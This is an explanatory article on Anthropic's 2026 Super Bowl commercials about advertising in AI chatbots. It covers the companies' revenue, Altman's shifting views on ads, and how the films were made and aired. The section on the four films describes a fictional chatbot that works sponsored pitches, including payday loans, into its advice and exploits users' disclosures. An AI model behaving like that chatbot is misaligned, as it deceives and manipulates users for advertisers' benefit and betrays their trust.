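# Anthropic's Super Bowl LX commercials about advertising in AI chatbots

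## Chatbot advertising and Super Bowl commercials at the start of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, released four short comic films in which a chatbot's advice turns into a sales pitch. Two of them aired as television commercials around Super Bowl LX on February 8. The films did not name OpenAI, but Fortune (2026) called them an obvious jab at that company's plan to sell ads inside its chatbot, ChatGPT. Anthropic published a written pledge to keep Claude free of ads alongside the films, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attacked the campaign the same day. The dispute reflected a difference between the companies' businesses, as OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, while Anthropic earned most of its revenue from sales to other companies.

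### How the two companies earned their money

Anthropic and OpenAI both build large language models, the programs that produce a chatbot's answers. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and it remained a nonprofit until 2019, according to Harvard Magazine (2024). ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made OpenAI a consumer business. In March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said he had wanted to run a research lab and had not expected to run a big consumer internet company.

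Seven cofounders started Anthropic in 2021. It sells Claude mainly to businesses, which pay by usage or by subscription. In October 2025, ARY News' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* reported that the company had more than 300,000 business customers, who brought in about 80% of its revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave the 80% figure in a television interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Metacast's *Davos 2026* (2026) dates the interview to January 22. By June, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* put the share at more than 80%. In an exchange quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a CNBC presenter summed up Amodei's reasoning, which was that businesses are a more reliable source of money than consumers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, found that nearly half of revenue came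 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic's revenue is easy to overstate because its announcements usually give an annualized run rate. Willison (2026) explains this as recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically the latest month multiplied by twelve. The run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion by February 12, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Actual revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, about half the year-end rate, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026) examined the prospectus in detail in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The run rates do seem to have been calculated honestly. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.731 billion, more than in all of 2025, and four such quarters would make about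 $19 billion, which is between the February rate and the $30 billion rate Anthropic announced in early April.

OpenAI was larger, and its revenue figures call for the same caution. ARY News reported that its annualized revenue had passed $13 billion in August 2025 and was heading for more than $20 billion by the end of the year. The DeepLearning.AI article *ChatGPT Shows Ads* says OpenAI took in $20 billion during 2025. These reports are unlikely both to be right, since a company earning at an annual rate of $13 billion in August would have taken in well under $20 billion over the full year. The DeepLearning.AI article also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $9 billion on computing power in 2025. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites internal documents, obtained by the news site The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion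 by the end of 2026.

### Why a large free audience draws advertising

Every answer a chatbot gives costs money to compute. Subscribers cover some of that cost but free users cover none, so a free chatbot becomes more expensive to run as it gains users. SmarterX points out that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users do not pay. Claude had far fewer users, free or paying. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 30% of US internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, compared with 5.4% for Claude.

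Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made the commercial case for ads to Altman in that March 2025 interview and told him that OpenAI was already late. Most people, he argued, will not buy productivity software even when it would clearly be worth the money. If advertisers pay instead, people can use the product without buying it, and the company earns more from each person as they use it more. Thompson also thought a chatbot would be unusually good at targeting ads. Google built its business on the few words people type into a search box, and people type far more than that into ChatGPT, so even crude ads would be well targeted.

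Altman was unpersuaded and said he would rather charge a lot for an automated software engineer than make "some number of dimes" from advertising. He suggested instead a fee of around 2% when somebody bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's research tool. Thompson answered that people who will pay for such things are a minority, and that most internet users are fine with ads.

This reasoning applies less strongly to Anthropic. It has fewer free users to show ads to than OpenAI, so it gives up less revenue by promising not to run ads in its chatbot than OpenAI would have. This difference is not evidence of whether Anthropic meant the promise.

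Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before OpenAI put them in its own chatbot. In January, PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, wrote that Microsoft and Google were earning billions from AI-powered ad placements, a category that includes more than chatbot ads.

### Blended and separate ads

The chatbot in Anthropic's commercials delivers blended ads, meaning sales messages worked into its answers in the same voice as the advice around them. OpenAI announced separate ads, which are labelled and appear apart from the answer, for instance in a box underneath.

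When an ad sits in its own box, the reader can see where the advice stops, and the company can leave the answer alone. If it is blended into the answer instead, the reader cannot tell whether the chatbot would have recommended the product without the payment. A blended ad need not sound like a commercial. In October 2025, Altman gave the hypothetical example, reported by Search Engine Land, of ChatGPT ranking a worse hotel above a better one in exchange for payment.

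Keeping ads separate from a chatbot's answers protects the answers, but it doesn't limit what the ads can draw on. OpenAI planned to choose ads for their relevance to the user's current conversation, so an ad could relate closely to something the user had just typed, even if it didn't change the answer above it.

### What Altman had said about ads

Altman had talked about advertising for years before OpenAI sold any, and critics quoted him heavily once it did. He never promised to keep ads out. In 2023, B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reported that he preferred subscriptions but would not rule out ads.

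In March 2024, Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hated ads "just as an aesthetic choice", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers had no influence on the answers. He then described a "dystopic" future in which a user asks ChatGPT something and it suggests buying a product or visiting a vacation spot. Anthropic filmed a blended ad of this kind nearly two years later. In the same reply, Altman said he was sure some kind of ad made sense for language models. When Fridman asked whether OpenAI could pay for its computing without advertising, Altman said he thought it could.

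Altman's most quoted remarks on advertising come from a talk at Harvard, where he said that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" to him and that he thought of ads as "a last resort". Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) dates the talk to October 2024, which looks like a mistake. SmarterX dates it to May 2024. An essay reprinted as DT Next's *For whose sake* places it in Harvard's Memorial Church, where Harvard Magazine reported that Altman spoke on May 1, 2024, to more than a thousand students at an event hosted by the venture-capital firm Xfund.

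His reason at Harvard was broader than the one he gave Fridman. He said ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. That objection also applies to separate ads, because a company that depends on advertising has to please advertisers wherever the ads appear on the screen.

Over the following year and a half, Altman's general dislike of ads softened, but he still objected to blended ads. When Thompson asked him in March 2025 whether serving billions of people meant advertising, he said, "I hope not. I'm not opposed." Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT ads could be coming soon says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported that in June, on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, Altman was "not totally against it" and praised the ads on Instagram. According to Barchart, he warned of a "trust-destroying moment" and preferred to put any ads outside the conversation,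 in a sidebar or a footer, where they would not affect the model's responses. On October 17, 2025, in an interview recorded on stage for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said he expected ChatGPT to try ads "at some point", though he did not think they were OpenAI's biggest opportunity. The hotel example comes from that interview.

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would begin testing ads for logged-in adults in the United States "in the coming weeks". The ads would appear in the free version and in Go, a subscription at $8 a month, making both of them ad-supported tiers, which are free or cheap versions of a chatbot that show advertising. The more expensive plans (Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise) would have no ads. OpenAI promised that the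 ads would be separate from the answers and would not influence them.

The NYU Stern center wrote that OpenAI "appears to have reversed course", and linked the change to the projected loss. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the company as broadening its revenue before a possible sale of shares. "Reversed" fits the tone of the Harvard talk but is too strong for the record as a whole, because Altman had left open the possibility of ads each time, and the ads OpenAI announced were of the kind he had said he could accept. The announcement does not answer his own argument about incentives.

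### Buying time in the Super Bowl

A Super Bowl commercial usually lasts 30 seconds and is shown once, in a national broadcast. NBC carried the 2026 game. Its parent company, NBCUniversal, sold 30-second slots for an average of $8 million and a "handful" for more than $10 million, a record, according to TVLine's *How Much Does A Super Bowl Commercial Cost In 2026?* (2026). There were more than 80 slots, and Media Confidential's *Super Bowl Commercial Prices Hit Historic Milestone* (2026) reported that all of them sold.

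Advertisers may have to commit more than the quoted price of a slot. Awful Announcing reported that NBC sold out of slots at $7 million in the spring of 2025, raised its price to $8 million, and asked buyers to spend another $8 million on its other sports broadcasts. An advertiser who accepted those terms committed $16 million, excluding production costs.

The Super Bowl gives advertisers a larger audience than any other night of American television. The NFL reported an average of 124.9 million viewers and a peak of 137.8 million in the second quarter, the highest in the country's history. At the average price, advertisers paid a little over six cents a viewer. Dubach warns in *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad* that a popular commercial and a jump in web traffic do not establish profitable growth, and that an ad should be judged by the extra profit it brings in.

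Many advertisers release or tease their Super Bowl commercials days early so that newspapers, morning shows and social media will discuss them, which brings publicity without paying for more airtime. Anthropic released its commercials on the Wednesday before the Sunday game, and Fortune reported that they were already widely discussed by kick-off.

AI was an obvious theme of the broadcast, but the number of AI companies advertising depends on the definition. The usual figure of 16 comes from Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses*, which counted technology companies whose national in-game commercials had been released or teased by February 5, including sellers of website-building tools such as Wix and Squarespace. At least five advertisers met the stricter definition of building their own large AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta. Meta advertised smart glasses. OpenAI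 had run its first television commercial during the previous year's game, and Anthropic was new to the event.

### Timeline, January 16 to February 11, 2026

The date of ChatGPT's first ads is hard to determine. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026), published on February 5, treated the test as already some weeks old, while Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* (2026) still described the ads as upcoming. By February 17, Fortune (2026) had reported that the ads were running. Most people who watched Anthropic's commercials in the first week had probably never seen a real ChatGPT ad.

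| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 16 | OpenAI announces that it will test ads in ChatGPT's free and Go tiers in the United States. |
| January 22 | Amodei, in Davos, puts business customers at about 80% of Anthropic's business. |
| February 4 | Anthropic publishes its pledge and releases the four films. Altman and Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, reply on X. |
| February 8 | NBC broadcasts Super Bowl LX. Anthropic runs a 60-second pregame spot and a 30-second in-game spot; OpenAI advertises its coding tool, Codex. |
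| February 9 | OpenAI releases a podcast episode in which Asad Awan, one of its advertising leads, explains the thinking behind ads in ChatGPT, as Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records. |

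## What the four films show

The four films belong to a campaign called "A Time and a Place", which the advertising agency Mother created and Jeff Low directed. Actors play the chatbot. Anthropic titled the films on YouTube with the users' questions, but reviewers mostly call each film by the single word that fills the screen at its start: "Betrayal", "Violation", "Deception" or "Treachery".

Many reporters listed the four words without matching them to the plots. Carroll (2026) matched all four in *Anthropic is going after ChatGPT in a buzzy new ad campaign*, and the technology blog Global Nerdy gave the same pairings.

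| Opening word | Who asks, and for what | Who plays the chatbot | What the chatbot sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | A man who wants to communicate better with his mother | A therapist | Golden Encounters, a dating site |
| Violation | A young man who wants a six-pack | A muscular trainer | Step Boost Max, height-boosting insoles |
| Deception | A woman with a business idea | A friend in a diner | Quick Dash Payday Loans |
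| Treachery | A student who wants feedback on an essay | A teacher | Discounted jewelry |

### The four scenes

Anthropic scheduled *Betrayal* as its pregame spot. In the film, a man on a couch asks a woman who appears to be his therapist, "How can I communicate better with my mom?", which is also the film's title on YouTube. Dunn and McCarthy (2026), in *Anthropic president talks debut Super Bowl ad, future of AI*, quote the start of her reply: "Great question. Improved communication with your mom can bring you closer." Her advice is sensible but generic. According to Video Highlight's *How can I communicate better with my mom?*, a machine-made summary of the video, she tells him to pay attention to his mother's emotions, start from points they agree on, and share an activity such as a nature walk.

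Then, without changing her expression, she suggests that if the relationship can't be fixed, he could "find emotional connection with other older women" on Golden Encounters, a dating site that "connects sensitive cubs with roaring cougars". ("Cougar" is slang for a woman who dates much younger men.) *Anthropic Super Bowl LX ads mock ChatGPT* (2026) also quotes her closing offer, "Would you like me to create your profile?" The man looks bewildered.

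The in-game spot came from *Violation*, also called "Can I get a six pack quickly?" A slight young man doing pull-ups at an outdoor gym asks a muscular man for advice. *Anthropic and Mother Win Super Clio for Best Ad* (Gianatasio) describes the 60-second version, in which the muscular man replies, "That is a clear and achievable goal," and offers to tailor a workout plan, which pleases the young man. According to *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* (Bort, 2026), the young man gives his height, weight and age, which is 23.

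The trainer responds that "Confidence isn't just built in the gym" and recommends Step Boost Max, insoles that "add one vertical inch of height and help short kings stand ..." ("short king" is friendly slang for a short man). He also has a discount code, "HeightMaxing10", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s hilarious Super Bowl spot skewers potential AI ads* (2026). SiliconANGLE's reporter thought the young man looked befuddled, while Pemberton, in *What happens when AI starts running ads?*, saw betrayal in his face.

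The user in *Deception* is a woman sitting in a diner with a friend. She asks, "What do you think of my business idea?", which is the film's other title. Carroll describes her as nervous and the guidance as warm. The friend tells her to do her research, get to know her audience and think of a catchy name, as a real adviser might. The friend then says new businesses often struggle with cash flow and recommends Quick Dash Payday Loans "because girl bosses need SHE-EO money quick".

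A payday loan is a small, short-term loan at a very high interest rate. Manifest Media's *Anthropic fires a well-aimed shot at ad-funded GenAI chatbots* (2026) gives the rate in the film as 400% a year, at which borrowing $1,000 for two weeks would cost about $150 in interest. The pitch also includes a credit check, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic*. The loan is the most dangerous of the four products. It is perhaps also the best disguised, at least until the pun, because new businesses do run short of cash and a friend who knew something about business could reasonably bring up borrowing.

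*Treachery* received the least press attention. A student asks her teacher to evaluate an essay and hopes for reassurance. In Carroll's account, the teacher reassures her, then starts pushing jewelry discounts midway through the feedback.

### How the films imitate a chatbot

The actors playing the chatbot look like ordinary people, so Low had to show viewers that they represent software, which he did largely through timing. shots' *Claude's ads promise not to run ads* mentions a small pause before each response, and Jones (2026), in *Claude Deception*, enjoyed the "laggy responses", whose delay resembles the wait for a chatbot's answer. The actors also speak in a slightly robotic voice, in which Pemberton recognized ChatGPT's "awkward, monotonous, sycophantic" manner.

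The scripts also copy the way chatbots phrase their answers. The characters playing chatbots praise the user before helping, with phrases such as "Great question" and "a clear and achievable goal." Chatbots also tend to end an answer by offering to do more, and both broadcast films use this habit. The trainer says "Would you like me to" when offering a workout plan, and the therapist uses the same words when offering to sign a man up for a dating site.

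Casting people as the chatbot also gives viewers a standard to judge it by. Viewers know roughly how a therapist or a teacher should behave, so they don't need to be told why a therapist shouldn't promote dating sites to patients. Felix Richter, Mother's chief creative officer, relied on this reaction. In a statement quoted in Corr's *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad*, he said the agency didn't need to explain why a sponsored answer was wrong: "We just need to show it."

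The casting, however, depends on the assumption that a chatbot owes its users what a therapist owes a patient. People who think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine have less reason to feel betrayed by ads, because they already see them beside their search results. The opening words depend on the same assumption, since only someone you trust can betray you. Carroll compared these words to the names of sins in a morality play.

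In all four films, the actor keeps the same voice and manner when the pitch begins, and no label shows where the advice ends. The films therefore show blended ads. Stone (2026) points out in *Claude Betrayal* that the conversation seems to be going well until the ad begins, so the ad surprises the viewer as well as the user.

The pitches also exploit what users have just disclosed. A man who admits to trouble with his mother hears about older women, and a woman with a new business hears about a loan. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls the products unrelated, which is fair if that means unrelated to the help people asked for, but most are closely related to what people revealed while asking.

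In *Violation*, the young man gives his height so that the trainer can plan his workouts. The trainer uses it to sell him insoles, although the young man never complains about being short. Global Nerdy's blogger wrote that the user is about to regret having told ChatGPT his height. The jewelry in *Treachery* has no such obvious connection to the essay.

The tagline follows the user's reaction. In the online versions it reads "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic changed the wording for television. The music is Dr. Dre's "What's the Difference", and PC Gamer's *Did they hit a nerve?* notes how well its refrain, "What's the difference between me and you?", suits the occasion. The question fits an ad that compares a company's chatbot with a rival's, and the tagline answers it.

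### What the films state and what they imply

The only direct claims about real products are in the tagline. Its first sentence was true, but some AI chatbots already had ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out that Microsoft had supported ads in its chatbot since September 2023, when it was still called Bing Chat. Perplexity, an AI search company, started an advertising business in November 2024, and Google began testing ads in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine, in May 2025. "Ads are coming to ChatGPT" would have been more accurate but would have named the rival.

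The second sentence, "But not to Claude", is a promise with no time limit. Jones thought it would be hard to keep, given what AI costs to run. The promise covers only Claude, and SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic had not ruled out advertising outside it. Viewers had to take the promise on trust, because a film can't provide evidence that a company will keep its word.

Few reporters doubted that the unnamed rival was OpenAI, because it had announced its ads less than three weeks earlier and the actors' delivery reminded several reviewers of ChatGPT. Carroll also saw the pull-ups in *Violation* as a reference to "Pull-Up with ChatGPT", an OpenAI commercial from the year before.

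Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, nevertheless told ABC News on the day of the release that the commercial "really isn't intended to be about any other company other than us". But the people who made it later wrote in their awards entry, D&AD's *A Time and a Place*, that the campaign followed competitors' announcements about ads, and that the films showed "just how unfunny our competitor's motives really are". Award entrants have a reason to make their work sound daring, but their account fits the films and the timing much better than Amodei's.

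The films also imply that the coming ads will be like the ones on screen. No line says this, but the editing suggests it. A viewer watches a therapist advertise a dating site, then immediately reads that ads are coming to AI, and naturally concludes that these are the ads in question.

The tagline is unhedged, but the campaign's makers were more careful when they described the films elsewhere. The announcement, published as Creative Salon's *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films*, refers to "a fictional ad-supported chatbot". The production company, Biscuit Filmworks, describes a dystopian near future and "what ad-funded AI could become" in its awards entry, Creative Circle's *Claude* (2026).

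Some commentators immediately objected to Anthropic's suggestion that ads would influence a chatbot's answers. In *Anthropic Just Dropped a Super Bowl Attack Ad on OpenAI*, Harvey reports that Jordi Hays and John Coogan, the hosts of the technology talk show TBPN, argued that OpenAI's ads would not work that way. Coogan called the suggestion "fear-mongering". OpenAI made much the same complaint.

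Bort thought the films were closer to the truth than that. She took their central allegation to be that ads would be matched to the conversation, and OpenAI had said they would be. But the films allege both that a chatbot will use what people tell it to sell them things and that it will work the sales message into its advice. OpenAI had announced a version of the first practice and ruled out the second.

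The comedy depends mainly on the ad being presented as the adviser's own advice. If the therapist had finished her advice and a card marked "sponsored" had then advertised Golden Encounters, the man might still have been offended that somebody had matched the card to his troubles, but he would not have mistaken it for his therapist's opinion.

In another respect, the films are milder than they could have been, because the therapist and the friend give sound advice before the sales pitch. The paid hotel ranking in Altman's example would do more harm because the advice itself would be wrong.

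The users also notice the pitch almost immediately, even in *Deception*. A comic film needs a turn that viewers can see, but a company hoping to profit from blended ads would presumably want them to go unnoticed. Carroll thought the real risk was "the quieter drift toward what pays", which is harder to film and less funny. The films exaggerate how rude a blended ad would be, and probably how easy it would be to detect.

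### What the films leave out

Nobody in the films uses Claude, so viewers never see how it would have answered the man's question about his mother. They learn that it will have no ads, but not whether its advice is good.

The films don't cover money either. They leave out Anthropic's reliance on business customers and the fact that Claude, like ChatGPT, has a free version. They also leave out the limits OpenAI had promised to put on its ads. On YouTube, the video's description linked to Anthropic's written explanation.

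The films also leave out questions about what to buy, which are a large part of what an advertiser would want from a chatbot, so any product the chatbot mentions is an intrusion. Biscuit Filmworks described the settings as therapy, healthcare, business advice and education, and said that the ads intrude on conversations "at their most vulnerable". "Healthcare" is a loose label for a question about stomach muscles, but all four users do have something personal at stake.

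Anthropic's written pledge, *Claude is a space to think*, gives more ordinary examples, including people who ask Claude to research running shoes, compare mortgage rates or recommend a restaurant. These people want a recommendation, so a paid one would look just like the answer they had asked for. The conversation would not take a sudden turn that bewilders the user, as it does in the films, and the user might never find out that the recommendation was paid for.

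## How the films were made, bought and broadcast

Most information about how the films were made comes from the people who made them. Mother and the production company, Biscuit Filmworks, described the work in award entries after the game, and the trade press ran a launch announcement around the release. Award entries can make a campaign look better planned than it was, but they are usually reliable about who did what.

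### The brief

In its 2026 entry for the Clio Awards, an advertising prize, the agency Mother put awareness of Claude at 17%, against 95% for "the market leader", presumably ChatGPT. Mother repeated both figures in its case study *A rallying cry for like minded problem solvers*, where it dated them to before the Super Bowl. It did not name the survey or say who was surveyed, or whether they had to name Claude unprompted or only recognize it. The two methods can give very different figures, so the 17% is a rough guide. The gap is plausible, because EMARKETER expected ChatGPT to have more than five times as many weekly users as Claude in the United States.

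Mother therefore had to tell most viewers that Claude existed as well as how it differed from its rivals. The agency wrote in the Clio entry that "a corporate announcement alone wouldn't work", because people were adopting AI quickly without trusting it much. In the case study, it added that most people disliked the idea of ads in chatbots but, after their experience with social media, accepted them as inevitable. Mother wanted the films to persuade people that they had a choice. It gave no survey results to show that people saw the ads as inevitable, so that claim may have been a hunch.

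TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Super Bowl attack ads take aim at OpenAI's ads product* (2026) noted that the films never ask viewers to download Claude. It inferred that Anthropic cared less about winning customers than about embarrassing OpenAI, influencing regulators and preparing for a sale of shares. The awareness figures suggest a more ordinary explanation. Few people had heard of Anthropic, so it may reasonably have wanted to become known before asking viewers for anything. Mother's remark about its "competitor's motives" in the D&AD entry suggests that embarrassing OpenAI was probably part of the plan too.

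### "Keep Thinking"

Anthropic was new to both advertising and the Super Bowl. According to Briefly's *Ad of the Day*, the company's first paid advertising campaign was "Keep Thinking", a multimillion-dollar campaign that Mother created and launched in September 2025. It ran during major sports events, on streaming services such as Netflix and Hulu, and in print. Its main film, which lasted 90 seconds, had a different director and production company from the Super Bowl commercials: Daniel Wolfe and Love Song. The State of Brand describes a montage of the world's problems, followed by the line "There's never been a better time to have a problem," and then Claude as a partner in solving them.

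Anthropic also sponsored the Williams Formula 1 team, which was its first sports sponsorship, according to PPC Land. Cripps (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mocks ChatGPT Ads in Super Bowl Debut With Claude* that the deal made Claude the team's "Official Thinking Partner".

The launch announcement, in Creative Salon, presented the Super Bowl films as an extension of "Keep Thinking". They look little like the earlier film, which is earnest and features Claude, whereas the Super Bowl films are comedies in which Claude never appears. The campaigns are linked by their argument, though that had also changed. Mother's case study describes "Keep Thinking" as a promise that AI would amplify human thinking instead of replacing it. The February announcement contrasted AI that expands thinking with AI that exploits attention, which suited a campaign against advertising much better.

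In the Clio entry, Mother described the comic films and the continuing "Keep Thinking" campaign as two steps. The films would make people uneasy about ads in chatbots, and the campaign would then introduce Claude as the alternative. This may explain why the films contain so little about Claude.

### The makers and the scripts

The agency Mother ran the campaign from London. Felix Richter oversaw it as the agency's global chief creative officer, with Tom Bender as executive creative director and Ben Shaffery and Adam Newby as creative directors. Andrew Stirk, head of brand marketing, led the work at Anthropic. Biscuit Filmworks' London office produced the films, and its American company supported the shoot in Los Angeles. Mihai Malaimare Jr. was the director of photography, and Scot Crane edited the films.

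The Clio credits also name 13 people from Edelman, a public relations firm, several of whom worked on "earned media", or press coverage that an advertiser doesn't pay for. Anthropic and Mother evidently put considerable effort into publicizing the films.

To write the chatbot's lines, Mother's team put the kinds of questions people really ask to a competitor's chatbot and studied the answers. The agency explained in the Clio entry that it borrowed specific words and ways of structuring a response so that viewers would recognize them. It did not name the competitor, but reviewers thought the lines sounded like ChatGPT. This research helps explain why the advice in the films sounds so authentic. If the competitor was ChatGPT, though, the writers had no ads blended into answers to copy, because OpenAI had announced only separate ones. The films combine a close imitation of how a real product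 talks with an invented form of advertising, which is much of the reason they are funny and OpenAI thought them unfair.

Claude had a small part in the production. According to The Stable, which drew on the launch announcement, it summarized research, sharpened briefs and helped with the production schedule, while people were responsible for the concept, scripts, direction and performances. The announcement also stressed that Low filmed "with real actors and production crews". By contrast, WHYY's *Super Bowl commercials try to overcome tough times* reported that Svedka, a vodka brand, hired an AI studio to help make its commercial for the same game.

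### Low's direction

In an entry for a Creative Circle craft award, Biscuit Filmworks called Low's direction "journalistic", meaning that he reported on facts that "happened to be both funny and interesting". He did not push for laughs or make the films dark for the sake of it. The company argued that the films would have had less effect if viewers had sensed an effort to be funny.

The entry is unsigned, so it may not be in Low's own words. "Journalistic" fairly describes the films' restrained, deadpan acting but not their content, since the chatbot, the products and the sponsored answers are all fictional.

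Casting was Low's other main concern, which the entry describes as "sorting between convincing and unconvincing actors". The parts were unusually hard to cast because an actor playing the chatbot had to be believable as a therapist or trainer but not quite natural as a person, and the actor opposite had to react as if to a human. Alyson Horn Casting found the performers.

### How quickly they worked

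OpenAI announced its ads on January 16, and Anthropic released the films 19 days later. Jones called this "a hell of a speedy response". If the makers began only after the announcement, they had less than three weeks to write and cast four films, shoot them in Los Angeles, edit them, add visual effects and get the rights to a Dr. Dre song.

Mother's D&AD entry places the idea after competitors had announced their plans, which implies that the agency started work after OpenAI's January announcement. But OpenAI's interest in ads was public well before then. Altman had said in October that he expected ChatGPT to try them, and PPC Land's chronology includes an internal OpenAI directive of December 2 that delayed the work on advertising. Mother could have started writing in the autumn and finished when the January announcement came.

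Anthropic may also have bought the airtime before it had decided what to show. TBPN Digest argued that OpenAI could not answer with a new commercial during the game, because advertisers commit to Super Bowl slots weeks in advance and production and review are hard to speed up. Anthropic faced the same constraints. In their entries, neither Mother nor Biscuit Filmworks gave dates for the scripts, the shoot or the airtime purchase, or described any ideas that were dropped.

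### Release and broadcast

Anthropic first showed the film on ABC's *Good Morning America* on Wednesday, February 4, and Daniela Amodei discussed it with Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News, as Dunn and McCarthy reported. The company put the films online and published the pledge the same day. Biscuit Filmworks later wrote in another Creative Circle entry that the early release was meant "to dominate a multi-day news cycle".

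Altman replied to the commercials within hours. PPC Land put his post at 9:01 p.m. Pacific time, which cannot be right, because SiliconANGLE had already quoted it in an article updated at 9:57 p.m. Eastern, about two hours earlier. PPC Land may have mislabeled a European time. Either way, he complained on February 4, four days before the game.

Anthropic bought two television spots for Super Bowl Sunday. It scheduled the 60-second film about the man and his mother for the last half hour before kick-off, and a 30-second cut of the six-pack film for the game itself. PPC Land reported beforehand that the in-game spot would run in the first quarter. *It Took Less Than a Quarter for NFL Fans to Be Sick* (Rasmussen, 2026) confirmed that two Claude commercials had appeared before that quarter ended, and reported that viewers were already irritated by the number of AI commercials.

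Only the six-pack film ran during the game, though several accounts wrongly say all four did. Stone wrote of four commercials "which ran during the Super Bowl", and Mother's own entries are easy to misread the same way because they refer to four films "aired pre-game and in-game". Before the broadcast, Axios listed one pregame and one in-game spot, and afterward WHYY counted "a pair of commercials".

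The other two films may also have aired on television. The Stable reported that the campaign would continue on television and online, in the United States and abroad, in the weeks after the game. The films also exist in more than one length. Gianatasio noted that the six-pack film runs for 60 seconds online, and the version of *Betrayal* that Stone reviewed in March was 30 seconds long, half the length of the pregame spot. Reviewers who discuss the same film may therefore have seen different cuts.

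### The size of the audience

Anthropic expected the two spots to reach a combined 120 million viewers. After the game, Creative Salon's *How Mother's Claude campaign won the Super Bowl* reported that forecast as the audience the spots had reached.

The measured audience was slightly larger. Nielsen (2026), which measures American television audiences, first reported an average of 124.9 million viewers, the figure the NFL published. It later raised this to 125.6 million because one of its data providers had failed to collect information properly from its devices on game day. The revised figure makes Super Bowl LX the second most-watched, behind the 2025 game at 127.7 million, though the comparison is approximate because Nielsen changed its method between the two games.

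Neither average gives the audience for a Claude commercial, because Nielsen averaged viewing over the whole telecast, from 6:40 to 10:28 p.m. Eastern time. Viewing peaked in the second quarter, after the in-game spot had run. The pregame spot was scheduled before kick-off, so it presumably fell outside the measured period. Its audience was probably smaller, since many people switch on for the start of the game. About 125 million is a reasonable estimate of the number of people watching the broadcast when the in-game spot ran, though some of them would have missed the commercial itself.

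Mother's case study claims more than 2,100 news stories about the campaign, with a "total reach" of 8.3 billion, roughly the population of the world. Reach figures typically add up the whole audience of every outlet that ran a story, so they count the same people many times and include many who never saw the story. The number of stories is more useful, and it indicates that the campaign drew attention well beyond the broadcast.

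### What the campaign cost

Anthropic did not disclose its spending, as SiliconANGLE noted at the time. At NBC's average price, the in-game spot would have cost about $8 million. The price of the pregame spot is unknown, but pregame time normally sells for less than time during the game.

TBPN Digest put the cost of the whole campaign at $70 million to $80 million without giving a source. At NBC's average in-game rate, the two spots, which totaled 90 seconds, would have cost $24 million. If NBC had also required Anthropic to spend the same amount on its other sports broadcasts, as it reportedly asked of some buyers, the total would have been $48 million. Production, public relations and the advertising that ran after the game would then have to account for the remaining $22 million or more.

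A total of that size is possible for a campaign that ran for weeks in several countries, but TBPN Digest is a weak source for it. The same article says Claude recommends the payday loan, when the film's point is that Claude would not. It also describes the fourth film as a direct attack on OpenAI's ads product, when the film is about a teacher selling jewelry. The evidence supports a cost of at least several million dollars, but not any exact total.

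### The change of tagline

The online versions of all four films ended with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," Carroll reported on the day of the release. SiliconANGLE expected both television spots to carry the same line, but the tagline on Sunday was "There is a time and place for ads," followed by "Your conversations with AI should not be one of them."

The Verge Today's *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026) said that the new wording made the commercial less directly about OpenAI. It gave no reason for the change and did not claim that Altman caused it, but it mentioned his complaint just before describing the change, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had backed down.

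The broadcast tagline does claim less than the online one in some respects. Online, Anthropic made a prediction about the industry and a promise about a named product. The broadcast line is an opinion about where ads belong, which nobody could prove false and which commits Anthropic to nothing. It also doesn't name the chatbot, which, by Mother's figures, about five in six people had never heard of. If Anthropic wanted to make the commercial harder to attack, the new line did that, but it also made the commercial somewhat less effective as advertising.

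But the idea behind the second line predated Altman's complaint. The campaign was already called "A Time and a Place" when Carroll wrote about it on February 4. The pledge, published that day, has similar wording: "There are many good places for advertising. A conversation with Claude is not one ..." Cripps also quoted Stirk using nearly the same words as the broadcast line, in an article apparently written before the game.

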